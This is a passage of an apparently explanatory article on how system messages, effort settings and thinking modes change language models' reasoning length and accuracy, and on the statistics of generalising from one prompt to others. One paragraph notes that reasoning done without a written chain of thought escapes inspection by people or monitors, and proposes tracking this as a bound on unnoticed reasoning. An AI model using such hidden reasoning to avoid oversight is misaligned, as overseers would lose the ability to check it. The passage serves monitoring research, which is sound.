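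The shorter reasoning did not clearly reduce accuracy. Under the 16,384-token limit, which nearly every response stayed within, accuracy with the message was 62.0% on GPQA and 75.7% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 60.6% and 75.6% without it. The GPQA comparison is too noisy to rule out a loss of up to about two points.

Another message had a larger effect: "Use a very concise reasoning strategy. Prioritize reaching a usable answer quickly." On MMLU-Pro, it cut the median length from 1,083 tokens to 679. When the researchers stopped the model at 512 tokens and took whatever answer it had, accuracy was 63.5% with the message and 59.7% without. Part of the gain came from more responses being complete by then (36.4%, up from 20.3%). With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the advantage shrank to one percentage point, which may be due to chance.

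As a control, the experiment also included a system message that mentioned a number and told the model not to treat it as a limit. Accuracy at 512 tokens with this message was 60.0%, so simply adding a sentence wasn't enough to produce the gain.

Removing the reasoning completely reduced accuracy much more. Qwen3-14B scored 50.4% on MMLU-Pro and 37.4% on GPQA when it had to choose an option immediately, about 25 points below its usual accuracy on each.

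The gpt-oss models' effort levels involve a similar trade-off. High effort can give the most accurate answers if the model has time to finish. But when Carlon and colleagues cut off high-effort reasoning at the length where a low- or medium-effort response had finished, the lower-effort answers were 14.5 to 26.3 points more accurate.

### Skipping the thinking block but keeping the steps

An empty thinking block can be much less harmful than an immediate answer, because the model may still work through the problem in its visible reply. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B skip its thinking with the same "finished thinking" sentence that Zhang and colleagues used. The model then wrote out a solution and an answer.

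On two sets of theorem-proving problems, the model did about as well without thinking as with full thinking, while using less than a third of the tokens. On the other benchmarks, which covered maths and programming, a single attempt was less accurate without thinking. But with both versions limited to about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, the version without thinking solved 51.3% of the problems and the version with it solved 28.9%. A thinking model that runs out of tokens may have to answer before it has finished reasoning.

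The instruction removed the long search, with its checks and false starts, but left the worked solution, so the results don't apply to a message that gets the model to give only the answer.

### How much can a model do with no written steps?

As models have improved, they have lost less by answering immediately. Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues measured this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, using 43 benchmarks and 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They used prompts and output restrictions to prevent any reasoning before the answer.

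For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate p to the time t that a person typically needs for the question:

ln[p / (1 − p)] = b + a ln t

Since longer questions are harder, a is negative. The model's time horizon is the time at which p reaches 50%. For GPT-5.5 it is about three minutes, so the model answers about half of the questions that take people three minutes. The horizon has doubled roughly every 373 days since 2019, with a 95% interval of 167 to 691 days.

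The three-minute figure is rough, with an interval from under one minute to about an hour. People's times for some of the benchmarks are also estimates by Claude Opus 4.7, not measurements.

A later post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's No-CoT Time Horizon*, tested a newer OpenAI model on 37 of the benchmarks. The table compares the two models' accuracy without reasoning.

| Task | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
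|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 100% | 100% |
| School maths problems (GSM1k) | 84% | 97% |
| GPQA Diamond | 64% | 89% |
| Competition maths | 39% | 77% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The same message suppressing reasoning could therefore barely affect Astra's performance on school maths but severely reduce it on a KenKen puzzle. A single time horizon does not show this difference.

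The horizon is also hard to calculate for Astra, which scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks. The fitted curve gave 2.5 hours, which the researchers thought was too high. They added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, assumed that Astra would fail all of them, and got about 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes. One commenter objected that the upper end of this range depends on the assumed failures, and would say only that the horizon is probably above eight minutes.

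To stop Astra from reasoning, the researchers combined a system message with the low effort setting. In a follow-up test using both, the model produced no hidden reasoning tokens in about 71,000 responses. Together they can evidently suppress hidden reasoning completely, at least on these tasks, but the test can't show how much the system message contributed.

The follow-up test added meaningless text, the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, to the user's message. Counting up to 500 raised Astra's accuracy on competition maths by 12.4 points. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that writing dots before the answer gave older models no such benefit. Astra can apparently use the extra computation even when the added text contains no reasoning steps. However, counting to just ten lowered its score on a set of numerical strategy questions by 14.2 points.

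A model that answers without a chain of thought also leaves no written reasoning for a person or a monitoring program to inspect. Ward and colleagues suggest that AI companies track the time horizon as a lower bound on how much reasoning could go unnoticed this way.

### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

Extra reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one, which token complexity alone doesn't explain. Gema and colleagues designed tasks on which this happens. In one, the model reads that someone has an apple and an orange, then some irrelevant probabilities or Python code, and must say how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but when it reasoned at length about the version with probabilities, it kept returning to the irrelevant details and its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%.

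Familiar wording can cause similar trouble. One question mentions a room of people and the chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one, but models tried to solve the famous birthday problem instead.

In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. When it reasoned more, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Showing it examples of other students and their grades largely corrected this.

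Asking a model for longer reasoning may not have the same effect as reasoning that happens to run long. On logic puzzles, the three Claude models generally became more accurate when a system message gave them a larger token budget. But when models chose their own length and five responses to each puzzle were compared, the longer ones were less accurate for all nine models tested. A model may write more because it is already struggling, in which case the extra length doesn't cause the error.

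These results also don't isolate the effect of a message that forbids reasoning, because the researchers switched thinking off in that condition too. Gema and colleagues found no decline in accuracy with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic benchmarks.

Turning thinking on also has uneven effects in newer models. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, it raised overall accuracy by 3.3 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 points for Claude Opus 4.6, but lowered it in several categories of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested how often models make things up. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors about what it could read directly in the context (1.7%, down from 3.7%) but more about cause and effect (25.2%, up from 20.1%). Errors about cause and effect may have increased because working out what would happen next gives the model more chances to invent a plausible step.

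Thinking can also hurt on tasks a model already does well. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters, found that Qwen3.6-27B was worse at recognizing palindromes when thinking was on. For Gemma 4 31B, thinking made almost no difference on four tasks it had nearly mastered.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) suggests why the benefit varies. In its tests, thinking models beat ordinary chat models on four of six benchmarks. On some tasks that reward step-by-step computation, the thinking models recovered from a detected mistake two to three times as often. On LogiQA2, a set of logic questions that the paper classes as pattern matching, the chat models recovered more often and scored higher overall. Sprague and colleagues had found average gains on logic, so a broad category such as "logic" doesn't reliably predict whether a particular set of questions needs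 reasoning.

Reasoning sometimes makes a model much slower while barely changing its accuracy. In *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), three open models predicted how individual people would answer survey questions. Turning thinking on changed accuracy by no more than two points, although the predictions correlated somewhat better with the real answers in some conditions. Each prediction took 3 to 21 times as long, depending on the model.

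## Why may a finding from one system message fail for other messages and models?

Suppose a developer tests one suppressing message on 500 questions and finds that it lowers the trigger rate by 40 points. That is enough questions to estimate the message's effect on that model precisely, but the estimate is a much poorer guide to the effect of another message with the same meaning, or of the same message on a different model. Researchers who have compared several wordings or models have often found that the effects differ, and testing more questions doesn't help predict how.

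### The same request in different words

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) provides some of the most direct evidence, although it studied another subject. The researchers tested ten models with three versions of a prompt for step-by-step reasoning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered most prompts directly with the second and third versions, as did Qwen3-4B with the third. The researchers excluded these three combinations of model and wording and kept the other 27.

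If the researchers had tested only the first version, they would have had no sign that any of the ten models might ignore a request to reason, but testing only the third would have shown them two models that did. They left the three failed combinations out of their analysis, which made sense because they were studying reasoning rather than whether models follow instructions. But if other researchers drop such failures without reporting them, instructions to reason will look more reliable than they are.

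The effects of requests for brevity vary in the same way. One system message that Munkhbat and colleagues tried shortened Qwen2.5-3B's solutions by 14%, and another shortened them by 97%. Neither shortened Qwen2.5-Math's solutions by more than 3%. These results fit Anthropic's warning that the exact wording can matter.

Older experiments on system messages measured accuracy rather than reasoning. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, Battle and Gollapudi (2024) tested 60 combinations of five options for an opener (such as "You are an expert mathematician."), three for a task description and four for a closer (such as "This will be fun!"). One option for each part was to leave it out, so one of the 60 combinations was no system message at all. The table shows accuracy on 100 GSM8K problems when the models also had to write a chain of thought.

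| Model | No system message | Lowest of the 60 | Average of the 60 | Highest of the 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 35% | 35% | 40% | 44% |
| Llama2-13B | 47% | 41% | 45% | 49% |
| Llama2-70B | 63% | 62% | 66% | 70% |

On Mistral-7B, every system message did at least as well as an empty one. On Llama2-13B, the average message did slightly worse than an empty one, though a difference of two problems in a hundred could easily be chance. When Llama2-70B answered without a chain of thought, no message beat an empty one. Battle and Gollapudi concluded that there may be no real trend in their results.

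*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2024) tested 162 roles in the system messages of four model families, using 2,410 factual questions. On average, giving the model a role didn't improve its accuracy. Picking the best role for each question in hindsight improved accuracy a lot, but methods for predicting that role often did no better than picking one at random.

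Luck could account for much of the improvement from choosing the best role for each question after seeing the results. If a model has a 5% chance of answering a question correctly with any given role, and the attempts are independent, there is a more than 99.9% chance that at least one of the 162 roles will produce a correct answer. Similarly, if a developer tries many system messages on one difficult question and keeps the one that worked, it may have worked only by luck.

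### Other models and longer conversations

An instruction can fail on a new model from the same company. For example, Anthropic's phrase "Answer directly without deliberating." is unreliable on Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. For routine requests to these models, Anthropic instead recommends lowering the effort setting for the individual message, where the developer's platform allows it. A developer who moves an application to one of these models may therefore have to change a setting rather than reword the phrase.

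Models from different companies can differ even more. When Huang and colleagues tested the conciseness message on one set of programming problems, it shortened gpt-oss-20b's reasoning by 49% and R1-Distill-Llama-8B's by 0.2%.

Neither example shows how much of the variation comes from the model, the wording, or the particular combination of the two. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) measured these separately by asking 12 models for unusual uses of a plastic bottle, 100 times with each of ten prompts. Some prompts used a different strategy, such as giving the model a creative persona, while others only changed the phrasing or added spelling mistakes. The table shows how much of the variation in the results came from each source.

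| Source of variation | Originality of the ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36% | 4% |
| Model | 41% | 51% |
| Combination of prompt and model | 12% | 11% |
| Repeated sampling | 11% | 34% |

The third row is the variation that remains after accounting for each prompt's average effect and each model's average result. For originality, its standard deviation is 58% of the standard deviation between prompts. A prompt that works well on average can therefore do noticeably better or worse than its average on a particular model.

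The prompt mattered nine times as much for originality as for the number of ideas, which none of the prompts was designed to change. So how sensitive models are to wording depends on the outcome measured and on how different the prompts are. All ten prompts were also about a plastic bottle, so the percentages might differ for another object, such as a brick.

Anthropic also reports that Claude tends to think less per request as a conversation grows, and *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found a similar change in the reasoning versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model. The table shows the average response length in tokens when a problem came alone and when it followed earlier turns in a conversation.

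| Version of Olmo-3-7B | Problem alone | After earlier turns | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think, after imitation training | 2,671 | 1,611 | −40% |
| Think, after preference training | 3,051 | 2,395 | −22% |
| Think, final version | 3,664 | 2,788 | −24% |
| Instruct (not a reasoning model) | 925 | 1,089 | +18% |

The reasoning versions wrote less after earlier turns, but the ordinary chat version wrote more. A long stretch of text before the problem had much the same effects. After earlier turns, the reasoning up to the first possible answer was only 5.5% shorter, while the reasoning after it was 21.1% shorter, so the models mainly cut back on checking.

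A system message could affect the first question of a conversation differently from the tenth. If the model almost always reasons about a question at the start, a message meant to suppress reasoning may seem not to work there. The same message may stop much of the reasoning later, when the model would reason less often even without it.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring?

*Brittlebench* (2026) found that changes to a prompt that preserve its meaning can lower benchmark scores by up to about 21% and account for up to half of the variation in performance. But scores also depend on the program that marks the answers. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that rigid marking causes much of the apparent sensitivity to wording, and that models are less sensitive than earlier tests implied.

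Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The traditional method of scoring multiple-choice questions compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed options, without reading its reply. With this method, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second model judged the written replies instead, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. On the MATH benchmark, where the marking program could recognize equivalent expressions, accuracy varied little between templates even with traditional scoring.

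*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes how scoring the replies to a single prompt badly can distort a result. On MMLU, accuracy with four prompts ranged from 83.9% to 85.3%, and differences related to the prompt made up 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of its replies ran past the length limit. If Messing had marked those replies as wrong, the share of variance related to the prompt would have risen to 70%.

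Tests for reasoning can go wrong in the same way. If one message removes the reasoning and another only moves it into the visible answer, a test that checks only the thinking block will report the same trigger rate for both.

Even with better scoring, the figure of 2.7% leaves out the change in reasoning that a suppressing message is meant to cause, because Messing's method requires all the wordings to ask for the same level of reasoning. The method treats the choice between a direct answer and a chain of thought as a separate part of the design.

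*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared a chain-of-thought prompt with a basic prompt and one that imitated the use of retrieved documents. It found that the choice of prompt accounted for little of the variance in the scores that models gave. But stable scores are weak evidence of stable trigger rates, because scores can stay the same when reasoning disappears, as they did when ChatGPT-3.5 stopped writing chains of thought for Hagendorff and colleagues' trick problems.

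Results on individual questions can also change while the average stays stable. Hua and colleagues had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked using all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, the model was right with some templates and wrong with others. On the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, the share was 48%. The models always picked the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain these changes.

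### Many questions don't make up for one message

Psychologists had the same problem in experiments on language. A researcher might show many people two lists of words and measure how quickly they responded to each. The standard analysis tested whether a difference in speed between the lists would also appear with other people, but not whether it would appear with other words. In 1964, E. B. Coleman complained that many such studies had little scientific point if their conclusions applied only to the words used, and little statistical evidence that the conclusions would hold for other words.

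The psychologist Herbert Clark made the argument famous in *The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1973). A factor is a fixed effect when the conclusions cover only the values tested. It is a random effect when the tested values are a sample from a larger set and the researcher wants to draw conclusions about the whole set. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) summarizes the argument that words and sentences have their own quirks, just as people do, and that an analysis has to allow for both.

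Barr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a pet-food company that compares two recipes for 28 days. Each day, a cat eats one recipe in the morning and the other in the evening, and on average the cats eat more of the second recipe. The company has 56 measurements, but they come from only seven cats. More meals would tell the company more about those seven cats but little about others. Similarly, a study of one system message on 500 questions is like a study of 500 meals eaten by one cat, and it tells us little about other system messages.

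The effect on the precision of a result is easy to calculate. Suppose the effects of messages of a certain kind vary with a standard deviation of sₘ, and the effects on different questions vary with a standard deviation of s_q. If a researcher tests M messages on N questions, the standard error of the average effect is

SE = √(sₘ² / M + s_q² / N)

A researcher can reduce each kind of variation only by sampling more of whatever varies. Messing's formula for language-model tests has the same form, with extra terms for judge models and other choices.

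Suppose effects vary between wordings with a standard deviation of 15 points and between questions with a standard deviation of 30.

| Messages | Questions | Standard error for messages of that kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 15.1 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 15.0 points |
| 5 | 500 | 6.8 points |
| 20 | 500 | 3.6 points |
| 20 | 50 | 5.4 points |

Testing ten times as many questions with only one message barely changes the standard error. Testing 20 messages on 50 questions gives a much more precise result than testing one message on 5,000 questions, and it requires a fifth as many message-question pairs.

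If the developer in the opening example ignored the variation between messages, the standard error would appear to be √(30² / 500), or about 1.3 points, and the developer would report a drop of 40 points, give or take 3. But the average drop for messages of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 70 points. The developer couldn't detect this from the data, because a test of one message can't show how much messages differ.

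More data can make a result from one model and one prompt more misleading. In simulations by Messing, one judge model, using one prompt, compared pairs of chatbot replies. The true value was an average over several judges and prompts, and the usual 95% interval should contain it 95% of the time. The interval came reasonably close to that with 100 comparisons, but with 2,000 it contained the true value only 78% of the time, because the extra comparisons had narrowed it around the result for that one judge and prompt.

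Published rankings of models have the same weakness. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for AI agents, a program called a harness gives each model its system message and tools. Messing analyzed the results of 17 models with six harnesses. The benchmark's published intervals clearly separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After Messing allowed for differences between harnesses and between tasks, the intervals of all 16 pairs overlapped.

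Comparing two kinds of message is even riskier. Suppose blunt and polite messages suppress reasoning equally well on average, and a researcher tests one blunt message on 500 questions and one polite message on another 500. With the standard deviations above, the two messages' effects will typically differ by about 21 points just because they are different messages. But if the analysis allows only for the choice of questions, any difference above 3.7 points will count as significant, so the researcher will wrongly find a difference between blunt and polite messages about 86% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

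Errors this large can occur in other experiments too. Forster and Dickinson simulated language experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976) and found that, in extreme cases, the usual tests could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate. Clark's proposed remedy could also be too cautious and miss real effects, especially when the materials differed little.

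The 15 and 30 points in the example are assumptions. The formula also assumes that each message adds or subtracts the same amount on every question, and it ignores the noise from sampling a limited number of responses to each question. Allowing for both would barely change the standard error. With ten responses per condition, trigger rates near 50%, and an extra standard deviation of 20 points for particular combinations of message and question, it would still be 15.1 points for one message and would rise from 3.6 to 3.7 points for 20 messages.

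The assumption that the messages are a random sample is more doubtful. Twenty messages that one researcher writes will probably resemble each other more than messages that 20 developers write for 20 products. The measured variation would then be too small, and so would the standard error.

A developer who writes a new system message has to test it, because even a precise average over other messages doesn't predict its effect very well. With 20 messages on 500 questions, the average effect is accurate to within about 7 points, but the effects of individual messages still vary around it with a standard deviation of 15 points.

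### A study that would support a general claim

To show that one-sentence system messages asking for an immediate answer reduce reasoning in hybrid models, a researcher would need to collect such messages from several people before seeing any results. The messages should all ask for the same thing. "Answer directly" and "keep your reasoning brief" make different requests, so they belong in separate groups. Hua and colleagues used paraphrases from a single language model for their templates. Such paraphrases are easy to produce but may be too similar.

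The researcher would then test every message on every question with every model. With 20 messages, 100 questions, five models and ten responses for each combination, this takes 100,000 responses. If effects vary as in the example above, the average effect on each model would have a standard error of about 4.5 points.

Testing only a few messages gives an imprecise estimate of how much the effect varies between messages. If the effects follow a bell curve and five tested messages have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard deviation for all such messages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 43 points. If 20 tested messages had the same standard deviation, the range would be 11 to 22 points.

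*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) measured how many brands language models recommend, but it tested too few wordings of one question to tell whether wording mattered. Its reliability score runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the differences between prompts are large compared with random variation. The score was 0.96 for 250 different questions, each asked five times, but only 0.27 for five versions of one question, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.52. In 35% of the resampled datasets used to calculate that interval, the versions didn't differ beyond random variation.

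Repeated responses are less useful for estimating an average. On MMLU, Messing found that, for a fixed number of requests, asking every question three times with one prompt gave an error 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as spreading the requests over more questions and, once those ran out, more prompts. But repeated responses are needed to find which combinations of message and question produce unusual results. The crossed design also gives each question 200 responses per model across the 20 messages, enough to estimate fairly precisely how such messages generally affect the model's responses to that question.

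The baseline should include neutral messages of similar length, such as instructions about tone or formatting, and an empty system message. Using several neutral messages would be safer because any single one could have unusual effects, as "You are an accurate calculator." did with ChatGPT. Five neutral messages and an empty one would add 30,000 responses.

To analyze the results for one model, the researcher could extend the log-odds formula used for the threshold account. If p is the trigger rate for question i with message j, then

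ln[p / (1 − p)] = aᵢ + x(β + uⱼ + vᵢ)

Here aᵢ is the log-odds that the model reasons about question i at baseline, and x is 1 when the message asks for an immediate answer and 0 otherwise. β is the average effect of such messages, uⱼ is how much the effect of message j differs from that average, and vᵢ is how much the effect on question i differs from it. A fuller version would add a term for each combination of message and question, and one for the differences between neutral messages.

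The standard deviation of uⱼ measures how much wording matters, and the standard deviation of vᵢ measures how much the effect of messages varies between questions. If messages only move a single threshold, every vᵢ should be zero.

Researchers sometimes use a simpler model in which the baseline aᵢ varies between questions but the effect doesn't. Barr and colleagues found that when the effect really does vary, leaving that variation out of the model can produce extremely high rates of false positives. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises that if a language model experiment uses the same items in every condition, the analysis may need to let the effect vary between items.

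The best way to check the result is to predict data that wasn't used in the analysis. The researcher could fit the model to 15 of the messages and predict the trigger rates for the other five, then repeat this with different messages left out. This check matters because a result may not hold for new data. In Battle and Gollapudi's tests of Llama2-70B, the best of their 60 system messages scored 70% on the 100 problems they used to choose it, but only 39% on another 100.

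Lucky selection can explain only a small part of that drop, because all 60 messages averaged 66% on the first set. The second set wasn't simply harder either, since a prompt that the model wrote for itself with the help of an optimization program scored about 60% on both sets. The choice of problems apparently affected one prompt's score much more than the other's.

Prompts written by a program can be very unlike anything a person would write, so they may need to be studied separately. One that Llama2-70B wrote for maths problems began with an order for a starship to plot a course through turbulence. It scored 66% on the 50 problems used to develop it and 52% on 50 others.

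The researcher should also leave out whole models and try to predict their results from the rest. This test is harder, and statistics can help less with it, because models aren't a random sample of all possible models and several versions from one company may share much of their training. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them deliberately. Separate results for each model are then more informative than an average. If the predictions fail for every model from a company that wasn't in the original sample, the claim should cover only the companies in that sample.

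### What one message can show

A study of one message can prove that an effect exists. If a message lowers a model's trigger rate on a question from 100% to 20% over many responses, then written instructions can suppress reasoning on that question, even if other wordings fail. One clear failure can also disprove a general claim. For example, the failure of Anthropic's phrase on Claude Fable 5.2 shows that the phrase doesn't work on every Claude model.

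One message is also enough for a developer who will use that exact message on that model. *Statistical inferences*, a guide to analyzing language data, calls this narrow inference, where the groups under study are of interest in themselves and there is no need to generalize to others. Only the users' questions will be new, and the developer can sample those from real traffic. For this developer, the standard error of about 1.3 points in the opening example is correct, and testing 19 other messages is worth the money only if one of them might work better.

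In *New Report* (2026), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology similarly distinguishes a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of questions like them. Among the 22 models it analyzed, some pairs differed significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider set. Both measures are valid, but researchers need to say which one they are reporting. Researchers studying a system message likewise need to say whether they are reporting the effect of that message or of messages like it.

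Trained switches are a special case. A study of Qwen3's "/no_think" command doesn't need to cover 20 paraphrases of it.

The developer's narrower result applies only to the conditions tested. The same sentence about reasoning may have a different effect if the developer switches to another model, rewrites a different part of the system message, or if conversations with users become much longer. Rerunning a saved set of questions with and without that sentence would show whether the effect has changed.
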